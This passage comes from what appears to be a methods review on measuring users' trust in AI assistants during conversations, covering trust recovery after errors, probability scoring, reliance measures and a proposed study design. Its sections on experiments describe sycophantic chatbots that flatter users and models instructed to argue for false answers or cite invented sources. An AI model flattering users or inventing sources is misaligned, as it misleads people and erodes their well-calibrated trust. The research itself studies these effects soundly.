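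For about half of them, the fourth manoeuvre ended in a malfunction. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road. In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers explained to some participants beforehand what could cause a malfunction and let them experience one in practice. The table shows average trust, from 1 to 7, just before the fourth manoeuvre, just after it and after the next one:

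| Group | Before | After | One manoeuvre later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and a single smooth manoeuvre restored it. When nothing went wrong, trust rose over the drive, from 4.88 to 5.72 in the first experiment. People who had experienced the malfunction ended with about as much trust as those who hadn't.

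Such a fast recovery is hard to reconcile with a model in which failures count for more than successes, because one success couldn't then make up for one failure. The people in the car may have been reassured to learn that it stops safely when its sensors fail. Or the low rating may have reflected momentary alarm more than a lasting change in what they expected of the car.

The explanation seems to have prevented the fall, but the evidence is weak. Each of the two malfunction groups had only 11 or 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's curve separately. Finding a significant dip in only one group doesn't show that the two dips differ. If the explanation did help, the result is relevant to AI assistants, which often come with a warning that they can make mistakes.

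### Weeks and months of use

Longer studies mostly don't show these sharp falls, partly because researchers measure trust too rarely to catch them. The German university employees rated their new invoice software only four times in 11 months. Their average trust was 3.85 out of 7 before the launch and about a third of a point higher shortly after they first used the software. It then stayed fairly level until the fifth month and rose again by the tenth, after the university had held extra training. The study had no comparison group without training, so it can't show whether the training caused the second rise.

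The first rise is even harder to interpret because it happened at the launch, when two of the three trust items also started to work differently. A more robust finding is that employees' general tendency to trust technology predicted their trust before the launch but not in any later survey. Once they had used the software, its qualities, such as ease of use, were better predictors.

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, had 242 people in the Netherlands use a virtual assistant that suggested a recipe every weekday for three weeks. At the end of each week, they rated its competence, benevolence and integrity on 11 items. Their average trust was 4.76 after the first week, 4.74 after the second and 4.81 after the third. The questionnaire passed the usual tests of measurement invariance, including the strict one, so there is no sign that a change in how people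 understood the items hid a change in trust.

Some people's trust probably rose while other people's fell, even though the average stayed flat. The published standard deviations and correlations imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between the first and second surveys and 0.6 between the second and third. Measurement error would account for only about 0.3, as estimated from alpha, which tends to understate it. The first survey came after a week of use, so the surveys would have missed any rise or fall during that week.

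Interviews and written answers can show differences between users that an average rating would hide. For *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 young Swedes and Norwegians to use My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, for four weeks. The participants answered open-ended questions three times and gave no numerical ratings. Some grew more comfortable with the chatbot and found new uses for it, while others became more critical as they noticed inaccurate answers or advertising.

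Many of them also trusted it for some things and not for others. One was delighted with its carbonara recipe, while another would use it only for inspiration because its claims were impossible to check. Landerberg and colleagues report that people learned how to phrase their requests and when to rely on the answers. If the participants had rated their trust each week, a rise in the ratings might have meant that they thought better of the chatbot, or that they had stopped asking it the questions it was bad at.

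A third study shows how a trend can appear without any individual changing. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The surveys included questions about how reliable AI seemed and how confident people were in its solutions. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the third. But people joined and left between surveys, so part of the increase may come from newcomers who already used AI daily. Any change in the group's average confidence could also be partly due to who took each survey.

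### Rating a language model after each answer

The closest match to Marta's situation is a 2025 experiment in which a language model answered trivia questions and made an error. After each answer, participants rated their overall trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings.

The error affected overall trust for longer than it affected ratings of individual answers, as one would expect from the two questions. People can rate the next answer highly straight away if it looks right, but their overall trust has to take the earlier error into account for as long as it is evidence about the model. A researcher who had asked only about individual answers would have concluded that people got over the error quickly.

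In this experiment people evidently noticed the error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when nobody points errors out. People discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that always, half the time or never argued for the right answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the always-right model 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 per cent. Without this feedback, people followed the always-right model 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 48 per cent.

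These figures describe reliance, since Jones and colleagues asked about trust only at the end. But they suggest that trust ratings might not fall either when an assistant makes mistakes the user can't see. Something like this may have happened in an image-classification experiment with simulated AI advice, in which trust ratings rose and distrust ratings fell after the advice got worse.

Researchers have also used trust levels during a task to decide how an assistant should behave. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave users reasons for its recommendation when their trust was low and reasons for the opposite answer when their trust was high, to help them make better decisions. These responses work against both low and high trust, so trust ratings collected this way can't show how trust would have changed without them.

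### What recovers after a mistake

A single rating like Marta's 5 can't show which of her beliefs about the assistant recovered. A small experiment suggests that such beliefs can move in different directions. In a master's thesis, Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (a different Guo from the one behind the Beta model), had 40 people build figures from blocks on instructions from either a robot or a human partner. The first round went well. In the second, the partner made a mistake. The partner then apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to do better. People rated their trust three times, and their average ratings of the robot, out of 7, were:

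| | After the good round | After the mistake | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely on it | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |
| Overall | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |

Perceived competence fell by 1.8 points and mostly recovered, while perceived benevolence rose throughout. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the overall score fell by only a third of a point. A researcher who looked only at that score would have thought the mistake hardly mattered.

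The robot's mistake probably isn't what made it seem kinder. The human partner's benevolence score fell slightly after the mistake, from 5.39 to 5.22. The robot's score started much lower, perhaps because people at first saw little sense in calling a machine well-meaning. After a second round with the robot, they may have warmed to it or begun to take the items more seriously. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* (Ning, 2025) reports a similar pattern over three conversations with a robot, none of which included a planned mistake. Trust based on feelings grew, trust based on the robot's abilities stayed stable, and people became more certain of their ratings.

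Guo can't show how much the apology contributed to the recovery in competence, because everyone received the apology, the explanation and the promise together and then had another round that went well. In the trivia experiment, the researchers compared three ways of responding to the model's error and found no difference in how trust recovered. That fits the idea that later correct answers account for most of the recovery, although a small difference would have been hard to detect.

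Some users seem to wait for those answers before they make up their minds. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's comments by type of error. When the chatbot had made something up, about 20 per cent of the comments said that trust would depend on its future performance, and about 18 per cent expressed a complete or future loss of trust. A user in the first group might give a 4 because they are still undecided rather than because they have moderate trust.

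Waiting restores trust only if the user can tell whether the later answers are right. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) warn that trust can be slow to recover when people can't judge the AI's accuracy. In their study, people used the AI's accuracy on familiar tasks to judge how far to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Marta could check the corrected deadline against her letter, but if she can't check the next ten answers, she may judge them by that one.

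No published study appears to have followed competence, benevolence and integrity separately through a mistake and its repair in a conversation with an AI assistant. Guo didn't report on integrity. The gap is serious because an invented source could damage a user's belief in the assistant's honesty, and correct answers might restore that belief much less than they restore belief in its competence.

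### Curves that appear without a change in trust

Recovery is the easiest pattern to produce by accident. Suppose a user's trust never changes, and a researcher collects ten ratings and compares the lowest with the one after it. The lowest rating is low only because of measurement error, so the next one will usually be higher. Under the optimistic estimate of that error for a single item, the apparent recovery will average about 0.9 points. The trivia and driving experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance when the failure would happen.

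Trust ratings can fall early because users' first answers were too high, and can level off because users remember their last rating and repeat it. A clear failure by the assistant late in the session helps to tell settled trust from repeated answers. A user who is still paying attention should lower their rating at least a little, but one who has stopped reading the question won't. This test is difficult in practice because, under the Beta model, an experienced user's trust may fall by as little as 0.02, which is too little to show on a seven-point scale.

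A survey can also cause a real fall in trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 31 per cent of participants described a significant loss of trust after encountering invented answers. Some of them hadn't known that language models make things up, and they probably lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

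## Whether reported trust matches what users do and how reliable the assistant is

Even when a user's reported trust rises and falls at sensible moments, it may not match how often the assistant is right or what the user does with its answers. To compare trust with the assistant's record, a researcher needs users to report their trust in a form that can be checked against that record. The simplest way is to ask users to estimate the probability that an answer is right before they find out whether it is.

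### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose an assistant gives 20 answers about tax, 14 of them correct. After each one, Marta and Jonas say how likely it is to be right. Jonas says 70 per cent every time. Marta says 90 per cent for each of the 14 correct answers and 50 per cent for each of the 6 wrong ones. A researcher can describe their judgements with these statistics:

- Bias is the mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. If it is positive, the user expects too much of the assistant.
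- Resolution is whether confidence is higher when the assistant is right. A simple measure is the mean confidence in correct answers minus the mean confidence in wrong ones.
- The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is 0, so lower is better.

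Jonas's Brier score = (14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21

Marta's Brier score = (14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.5²) / 20 = 0.082

| | Jonas | Marta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Bias | 0 | +0.08 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.082 |

Jonas's confidence matches the assistant's overall record exactly, but it doesn't help him decide which answers to check. Marta slightly overestimates the assistant overall, but if she checked only the six answers she doubted, she would catch every mistake. Her Brier score is much better because she can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

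The Brier score also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If the assistant were right 95 per cent of the time and Jonas always said 95 per cent, his score would improve from 0.21 to about 0.05, although he still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. So a better score in the second half of a conversation may only mean that the questions got easier. A researcher can allow for this by comparing the user's score in each half with the score the user would get by always stating the assistant's accuracy in that half.

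Twenty answers are also too few to measure a small bias. An assistant with a long-run accuracy of 70 per cent will usually get between 10 and 18 of 20 questions right. If Jonas said 70 per cent throughout, he would be correct about the long-run accuracy but could still appear to have a bias anywhere from +0.20 to −0.20.

One advantage of the Brier score is that users do best, on average, by saying what they expect. Suppose Marta thinks an answer is 70 per cent likely to be right but says 40 per cent because she is annoyed. Lower scores are better, and her expected score is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4², or 0.30, compared with 0.21 if she had said 70. If a researcher pays users for low scores, those who sound warier than they are can expect to earn less. The payment might also make users check answers they would otherwise accept.

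A researcher can't score an agree–disagree rating against whether the assistant's next answer is correct. If a user rates "I can trust the assistant" as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the next answer is wrong, the researcher can't tell whether the 5 was too high, because the rating doesn't predict anything definite. Converting it to a percentage doesn't help. A 5 is two-thirds of the way from 1 to 7, which suggests 67 per cent, but the user never said that 7 meant certainty or that the steps were equal.

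If users rate their trust in each answer separately, a researcher can use the ratings to measure resolution, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. For example, 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones make 84 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the researcher can count how often the correct answer got the higher rating. To calculate bias or the Brier score, the researcher needs ratings that are actual probabilities.

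Even a confidence rating given as a percentage isn't always a probability. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100 per cent before and after discussing them with a language model. On the last question, their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 51 to 47 per cent. Each question had only two options, so a student who thought their answer was 21 per cent likely to be right should have chosen the other one. The students presumably used 0 to mean a pure guess, as Jones and colleagues assume in their calculations. A rating of 76 then corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and the students' bias after the conversation (their average confidence minus the share of correct answers) was +0.41. If the ratings are read directly as probabilities, the bias was +0.29.

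Scoring is also harder for integrity than for competence, because researchers seldom have a series of 20 occasions on which an assistant could have lied and they know whether it did.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues measured reliance by whether the model talked students into its answer. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the model persuaded students who had started out disagreeing with it, and how they rated it at the end on scales from 1 to 7:

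| Model | Persuaded, first conversation | Persuaded, fourth conversation | Would follow its advice | How often it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 2.5 | 5.6 |

Each percentage comes from only about 20 students, so the exact figures are uncertain. The always-wrong model did worse even in the first conversation, before anyone knew its record, probably because it was arguing against students who were confident and correct.

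Students' estimates of how often the model was wrong closely matched its record. Their stated willingness to follow its advice hardly differed between the model that was always right and the one that was right half the time, even though by the fourth conversation the first persuaded 95 per cent of students and the second 54 per cent. Asking only about willingness would have missed most of what the students had learned.

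In the second experiment, students didn't learn the correct answers, and the models' success at persuading them didn't change systematically over the first four conversations. On the final question, which the students had been unsure about, all three models persuaded about 90 per cent of them. But the students rated the always-right model as being wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 for both). Their ratings showed some awareness of the difference between the models, but this difference didn't affect their final decisions.

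Jones and colleagues suggest two explanations. The students may have had a vague suspicion too weak to change what they did. Or they may have based their ratings on their own behaviour, remembering that they had often disagreed with a model and concluding that it must often have been wrong. In the second case, the ratings and the behaviour would be related even though trust hadn't caused either.

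Persuasion is also an imperfect measure of reliance. If a model gives Marta a convincing proof, she can accept the conclusion without trusting the model. In a third experiment, some students received only a sentence stating which answer was correct. They had no argument to judge, so their choices depended more directly on trust in the source. Among those who got feedback, the share who followed the always-wrong hints fell from 29 to 4 per cent over four questions, while the share who followed the always-right hints stayed at about 30 per cent.

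### More trusted advice, similar decisions

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), ratings differed a great deal but behaviour hardly differed. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed this with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so the choice involved real money.

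Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, at 5.64 against 4.35 out of 7 (d = 0.92). The four items covered competence, honesty, loyalty and whether the advisor consistently gave its best answer. But average donations were similar, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

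This doesn't show that the trust ratings were meaningless, because the two kinds of advisor gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisors £35.90, so even someone who trusted the chatbot far more would have had little reason to donate a different sum. The advice also often affirmed what participants already planned to do, in 87 per cent of conversations with the chatbot and 47 per cent of those with human advisors.

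A common measure of reliance on advice, the weight of advice, makes the difficulty clear:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If Jonas plans to give £20, the advisor suggests £40 and he gives £30, he has moved £10 of the suggested £20, so the weight is 10 / 20, or 0.5. If the advisor tells him that £20 sounds right, the formula divides by zero, and giving £20 doesn't show whether he followed the advice or ignored it. A better test of the ratings would have both kinds of advisor recommend amounts well above or below what people had planned, and check whether people moved further towards the recommendations of the advisor they trusted more.

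### Reliance and appropriate reliance

More reliance isn't always better, so the amount of reliance is a poor standard for judging trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all 20 of the tax assistant's answers will benefit from the 14 correct ones, but hasn't shown that they can tell those from the six wrong ones.

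Ten of the experiments used a pair of measures that require people to answer each question themselves before they see the AI's advice. Suppose Marta answers 20 questions this way. In 8 cases she is wrong at first and the assistant is right, and she switches to its answer in 6 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 6 / 8, or 0.75. In 4 cases she is right at first and the assistant is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 3, so her relative self-reliance is also 0.75. The remaining 8 questions don't count, because she and the assistant were both right or both wrong. Someone who always accepted the assistant's answer would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

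Asking Marta for a first answer may make her think harder about the question than she would at home. But without that answer, a researcher can't tell whether she followed the assistant or already agreed with it.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. This is expected because a single rating of the whole assistant describes a user's general attitude, while appropriate reliance depends on many separate decisions. A user who gives the assistant a 5 may accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, or do the opposite.

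### Trusting a verdict one agrees with

People often have no way to check an answer except to compare it with their own opinion. Park, Deng and colleagues studied this with moral questions in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had a deliberate flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

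Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82, but trust also fell when people noticed flaws in the reasoning. Average trust was 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for invented details. Missing steps were harder to spot, and trust fell only to 2.86. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average rating of 1.99, while those who didn't gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning.

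The correlation doesn't show that agreement caused trust. Spotting a contradiction may lead someone both to reject the verdict and to trust the system less. The two questions also appeared one after the other, used the same seven-point format, and followed a question about errors that may have made people more wary.

Even if agreement did cause trust, the trust could be reasonable. If Jonas thinks his moral judgement is better than a coin toss, then a verdict he agrees with is evidence that the system judges well. But this evidence is only as good as his own judgement, and he will also agree every time with an assistant that finds out what he thinks and repeats it.

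### Two experiments on flattery

Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Two experiments on how sycophancy affects users' trust seem to contradict each other.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot treated some participants' actions as justified and the others' as unjustified. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it took their side, and they were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

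In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), trust ratings rose among people who used ordinary ChatGPT and fell among those who used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. The hundred participants, half in each group, answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They had to use their assigned version for the first question and could choose whether to use it for the other two.

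| | Cheng and colleagues | Carro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | A personal conflict | Factual questions |
| Flattering model compared with | One that criticised the user | Ordinary ChatGPT |
| Trust measure | Performance and moral items from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, answered once | An eight-item scale for AI, answered before and after |
| Trust in the flattering model | Higher by 0.43 (performance) and 0.45 (moral) on a scale from 0 to 7 | Fell, by less than a point on each five-point item |
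| Behaviour | Not measured; people said they were more likely to use it again | 58% used and followed it throughout, against 94% for ordinary ChatGPT |

The experiments' different comparisons explain much of the contradiction between their results. Cheng and colleagues' flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so it was fairly typical of the assistants people were used to. They compared it with an unusually harsh model, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable. Carro compared an ordinary assistant with one whose agreement was, by her own account, highly exaggerated. In both experiments, people placed more trust in the assistant that behaved more like an ordinary one.

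Studies with more than two levels of flattery support this reading. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when responses became sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant had the highest average trust, 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the objective version.

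The task probably matters too. People may see through flattery more easily when they guess the month Napoleon died than when they ask who was right in a quarrel, because they can know or suspect that their guess was wrong but can't look up who was right.

Carro showed half of each group the correct answers to find out whether false information or the flattery itself reduced trust. In the flattered group, the fall in ratings was statistically significant among people who saw the correct answers (p = 0.002) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). The subgroups were too small for this to show that seeing the answers made a difference. Carro also excluded 70 people, some of them because the flattering model gave accurate answers despite its instructions. Only the flattered group could lose people this way, so the two groups may have ended up with different kinds of people.

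In this experiment, the model agreed with whatever the flattered people had said, so they "followed" it by keeping their own answers. Of those who never saw the correct answers, 16 used the model and followed it on all three questions, and 15 of those 16 said that its responses weren't reliable or accurate. As with the donation that an advisor approves, their final answers can't show whether they depended on the advice, so this result isn't clear evidence of reliance without trust.

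### Do the ratings track integrity or agreeableness?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people may have found the chatbot more honest because it took their side, but the 0.45-point rise in the average moral score can't show whether they did. Two of the score's six items were "is truthful" and "has integrity", but it also included "is considerate", "is genuine" and "has goodwill". A user could reasonably rate a friendly chatbot as more considerate, and a rise of about 0.9 points in each of these last three items alone could have produced the whole increase.

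Performance trust rose by almost the same amount, although its items were about whether the chatbot was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. This suggests that a general good impression raised all the ratings. Alternatively, people who believed they were in the right may have taken the chatbot's support as a sign of good judgement, and its good judgement as a sign of honesty.

Other evidence suggests that agreement isn't the main influence on trust ratings. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who thought the chatbot had agreed with them more also rated it as more trustworthy, but the correlation was only 0.22. They were also less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them (a correlation of −0.41). This is worrying because a manipulative assistant might well begin by agreeing. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig,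 Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot warmer and more human in style for some of 2,400 people in six countries. This didn't consistently raise trust, whether they measured it with survey questions or with a game played for money.

People may also like flattery for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that most users preferred a sycophantic assistant because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Users' answers about whether they would return to an assistant could therefore be a misleading measure of how much they trust it.

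When a model is dishonest, users may not be able to tell. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the always-wrong model was instructed to argue for false answers. The students who talked to it gave almost equal ratings to two explanations for its errors, that it was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). They had learned that it was unreliable but not whether to doubt its competence or its integrity, so even a well-designed integrity scale could not have recorded a clear belief that it was dishonest.

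A researcher could separate integrity from agreeableness by varying honesty and agreement independently. Suppose an assistant says that it has checked the tax office's website, then either approves Marta's plan to deduct her laptop or advises against it. Some users later find out that it did check, and others that it didn't. If discovering the lie lowers integrity ratings by a similar amount whether or not the assistant approved the plan, the ratings reflect honesty. If users largely overlook the lie when the assistant approved the plan, the ratings partly reflect agreeableness.

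### Why trust and behaviour should sometimes differ

Defenders of trust scales can reply that a perfect measure of trust still wouldn't predict behaviour perfectly, because behaviour also depends on workload, on stakes and on the effort of checking. A simple calculation shows how large these influences can be. If p is the probability that an answer is right, it is worth checking when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of checking

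Suppose Marta would be fined 100 euros for missing a deadline, and the time needed to check the date is worth 5 euros to her. She should check whenever she thinks the assistant's answer is less than 95 per cent likely to be right. If her confidence drops from 90 to 60 per cent, she will keep checking, so her behaviour won't show the loss of trust. A drop from 96 to 94 per cent would make her start checking, although hardly any rating scale could detect it. If the fine were only 20 euros, she would check only when her confidence was below 75 per cent.

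People seem to consider the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much to rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI when a mistake would matter a lot, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when it would matter little, such as misjudging the mood of a tweet.

How much users rely on an assistant also depends on their own knowledge. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the always-wrong model persuaded 35 per cent of students in the fourth conversation and 61 per cent in the fifth. The students had just seen it make another mistake, so they had no reason to trust it more, but they had been much less sure about the fifth question. Treating reliance as a direct measure of trust would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the mistake had increased trust.

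Users may also change their beliefs about how reliable an assistant is without becoming more or less willing to act on its advice. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

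Records of behaviour are incomplete too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a conversation log shows what users say next but mostly leaves out their private beliefs and later decisions. If Marta thanks the assistant for telling her the deadline and then looks for the tax office's letter to check it, the log will suggest that she accepted the answer.

Differences in stakes or effort may explain some gaps between users' trust ratings and their behaviour. But if researchers could explain every gap this way, no result would count against a trust scale. They can avoid this by holding stakes and effort constant, or by deciding before the study what gap they would accept as evidence against the scale.

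### Which mismatches count against a scale

A mismatch between reported trust and users' behavior or the assistant's reliability counts against a scale if the scale misrepresents what users think. An accurate scale can still show a mismatch, because users may be wrong about the assistant or have good reasons to act against their level of trust.

| Mismatch | Does it count against the scale? |
| --- | --- |
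| Ratings are high, but the assistant makes errors that users can't see | No. Users trust it too much, and the scale reports this correctly |
| Ratings fall, but users go on accepting answers | Not by itself. They may have no alternative, or checking may not be worth the effort |
| Reliance changes with the stakes or with users' own knowledge, but ratings don't | No. Trust may have stayed the same |
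| Two advisors get different ratings but lead to the same decisions | Not if they gave the same advice |
| Users know that several answers were wrong and expect more errors, but their competence ratings stay the same | Yes |
| Users know that the assistant lied, but rate its integrity highly if it agreed with them | Yes, if they don't believe that it is honest |
| With similar tasks, stakes and knowledge, users who give higher ratings are no more likely to depend on the assistant | Yes, if the study is large enough and the choice really requires them to depend on it |

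The hardest case is a report that doesn't match the assistant's record, as when Marta says an answer is 40 per cent likely to be right but the assistant is right 70 per cent of the time. To test whether 40 per cent is what she expects, a researcher can offer her a prize and let her choose whether to win it if the answer is right or if a coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on the answer, she must think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be right, so her report understates what she expects.

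## How to measure trust during a conversation

Researchers can't stop participants from getting tired, being polite or starting with ratings that are too high, but they can design a study so that most of these effects show up as differences between groups. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that is a good starting point. Participants spend an hour on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with drones and ground robots, during which a machine makes serious mistakes, such as missing a bomb. They fill in a full trust scale before the mission, halfway through and afterwards, and answer one short question every ten minutes.

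A similar study of an AI assistant could have 30 turns, each with a participant's question and the assistant's reply. Participants would fill in a practice tax return for an invented freelancer, and the researchers would pay them for each correct entry. The assistant would be right on every turn except the 10th and the 20th. One error would be a wrong deadline, and the other a false rule backed by a leaflet that doesn't exist. Software would randomize the order of the two errors so that researchers could tell a reaction to an invented source from a reaction to a second mistake.

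Each turn has up to five steps:

1. Marta asks her question and reads the reply.
2. She makes her entry, after looking the answer up in the official guidance if she wants to spend the time.
3. On some turns, a panel beside the chat asks how likely the reply is to be correct.
4. The software shows the correct entry, and says so if a source doesn't exist.
5. On some turns, the panel asks how much she trusts the assistant.

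The fourth step makes sure that Marta knows about both errors. Without it, a steady rating could mean that an error didn't bother her or that she never noticed it. However, real users rarely get such feedback, so the study can't show how trust develops when errors stay hidden.

The software assigns 600 people at random to four groups of 150:

| Group | Full scale at the start | Prompts during the conversation | Planted errors |
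| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unprompted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unasked | No | No | Yes |

Everyone fills in the full scale at the end, and the software records which answers each person looked up.

### What to ask

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, recommend using validated scales in their original wording, and single questions only when there is no alternative. Here, answering a full scale after every reply would take longer than completing the tax return, so participants answer it only at the start and the end. The researchers could use Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which covers every belief except benevolence, and add the benevolence items from Mayer and Davis's questionnaire, replacing "top management" with "the assistant". Because this changes the original wording,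 they would need to check that the adapted items still measure benevolence.

The opening score can show how people differed before the conversation, but it is a poor baseline for measuring change. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, plots each person's later trust ratings as changes from a rating they gave beforehand. If that first rating is half a point too high, every later value on the person's curve will be half a point too low.

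The short trust question could be "How much do you trust the assistant to answer your remaining tax questions correctly?", with answers from 1 to 7. It adapts a question from Ficke and colleagues, who ask how much participants trust each machine "to do what is expected of them" from that point on. Both versions specify who is being trusted, to do what, and when, so Marta is less likely to interpret the question differently each time she answers it. But the question is mainly about competence, so she could answer 6 while doubting the assistant's honesty.

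The other short question is "How likely is it that the assistant's last answer is correct?", answered on a scale from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 per cent (certainly right). Researchers can score these estimates against the assistant's record. Marta answers the question after making her entry, so it can affect only what she does on later turns. If she has already looked the answer up in the guidance, her estimate mostly reflects what she found there, and researchers should analyse it separately.

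The panel is separate from the chat, and a note explains that the assistant never sees the answers. This should make users less likely to give polite ratings, and it keeps Marta's ratings from influencing the assistant's replies. Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, propose instead that trust questions become part of the conversation. They argue that questionnaires interrupt people, and that a statement such as "the system is suspicious" can influence the answer. They suggest asking open-ended questions, such as what the user thinks of the system's performance, and then asking the user to explain. They also raise the question of whether the assistant or a separate agent should do the asking, but they didn't test this. The tax study could test it by adding a fifth group in which the assistant itself asks the same two questions.

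### When to ask

Walker and colleagues advise researchers to identify in advance when trust might change and to time their measurements accordingly. In the tax study, those times are after the 10th and 20th turns. But if prompts came only then, Marta would soon learn that a question about trust means something has gone wrong. Researchers would also have no ratings of how her trust recovered.

The software has an 80 per cent chance of prompting each person after the 10th and 20th turns and a 15 per cent chance after any other turn. Over 30 turns, each person gets about six prompts on average (2 × 0.8 + 28 × 0.15 = 5.8). The error-free group has the same schedule, although the assistant's 10th and 20th answers to that group are correct.

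With this schedule, only about 22 of the 150 people in a group answer after any one ordinary turn. If ratings vary as much as they did within McGrath and colleagues' groups, the average for one of these turns has a standard error of about 0.26 points, which is too large to track recovery turn by turn. Researchers could combine ratings from several turns or raise the probability of asking for a rating in the few turns after each error.

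### Leaving questions out on purpose

Every prompt includes the trust question, and a randomly chosen half also include the probability question. Methodologists call this planned missingness. It reduces the number of questions, and because the omissions are random, they are unrelated to how users feel. This makes them much less of a problem than the gaps left by annoyed users who skip a prompt.

In *Routinely randomise the display and order of items*, Arslan, Reitz and colleagues used planned missingness to look for effects of repeated questions. They studied 1,259 women who could make diary entries for up to 70 days. The diary began with six items about mood and similar states, in random order, and each item had a fixed probability of 20, 40 or 80 per cent of appearing. Some women therefore first saw an item on the first day and others a week later, so the researchers could compare first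 answers with repeat answers from the same day of the diary.

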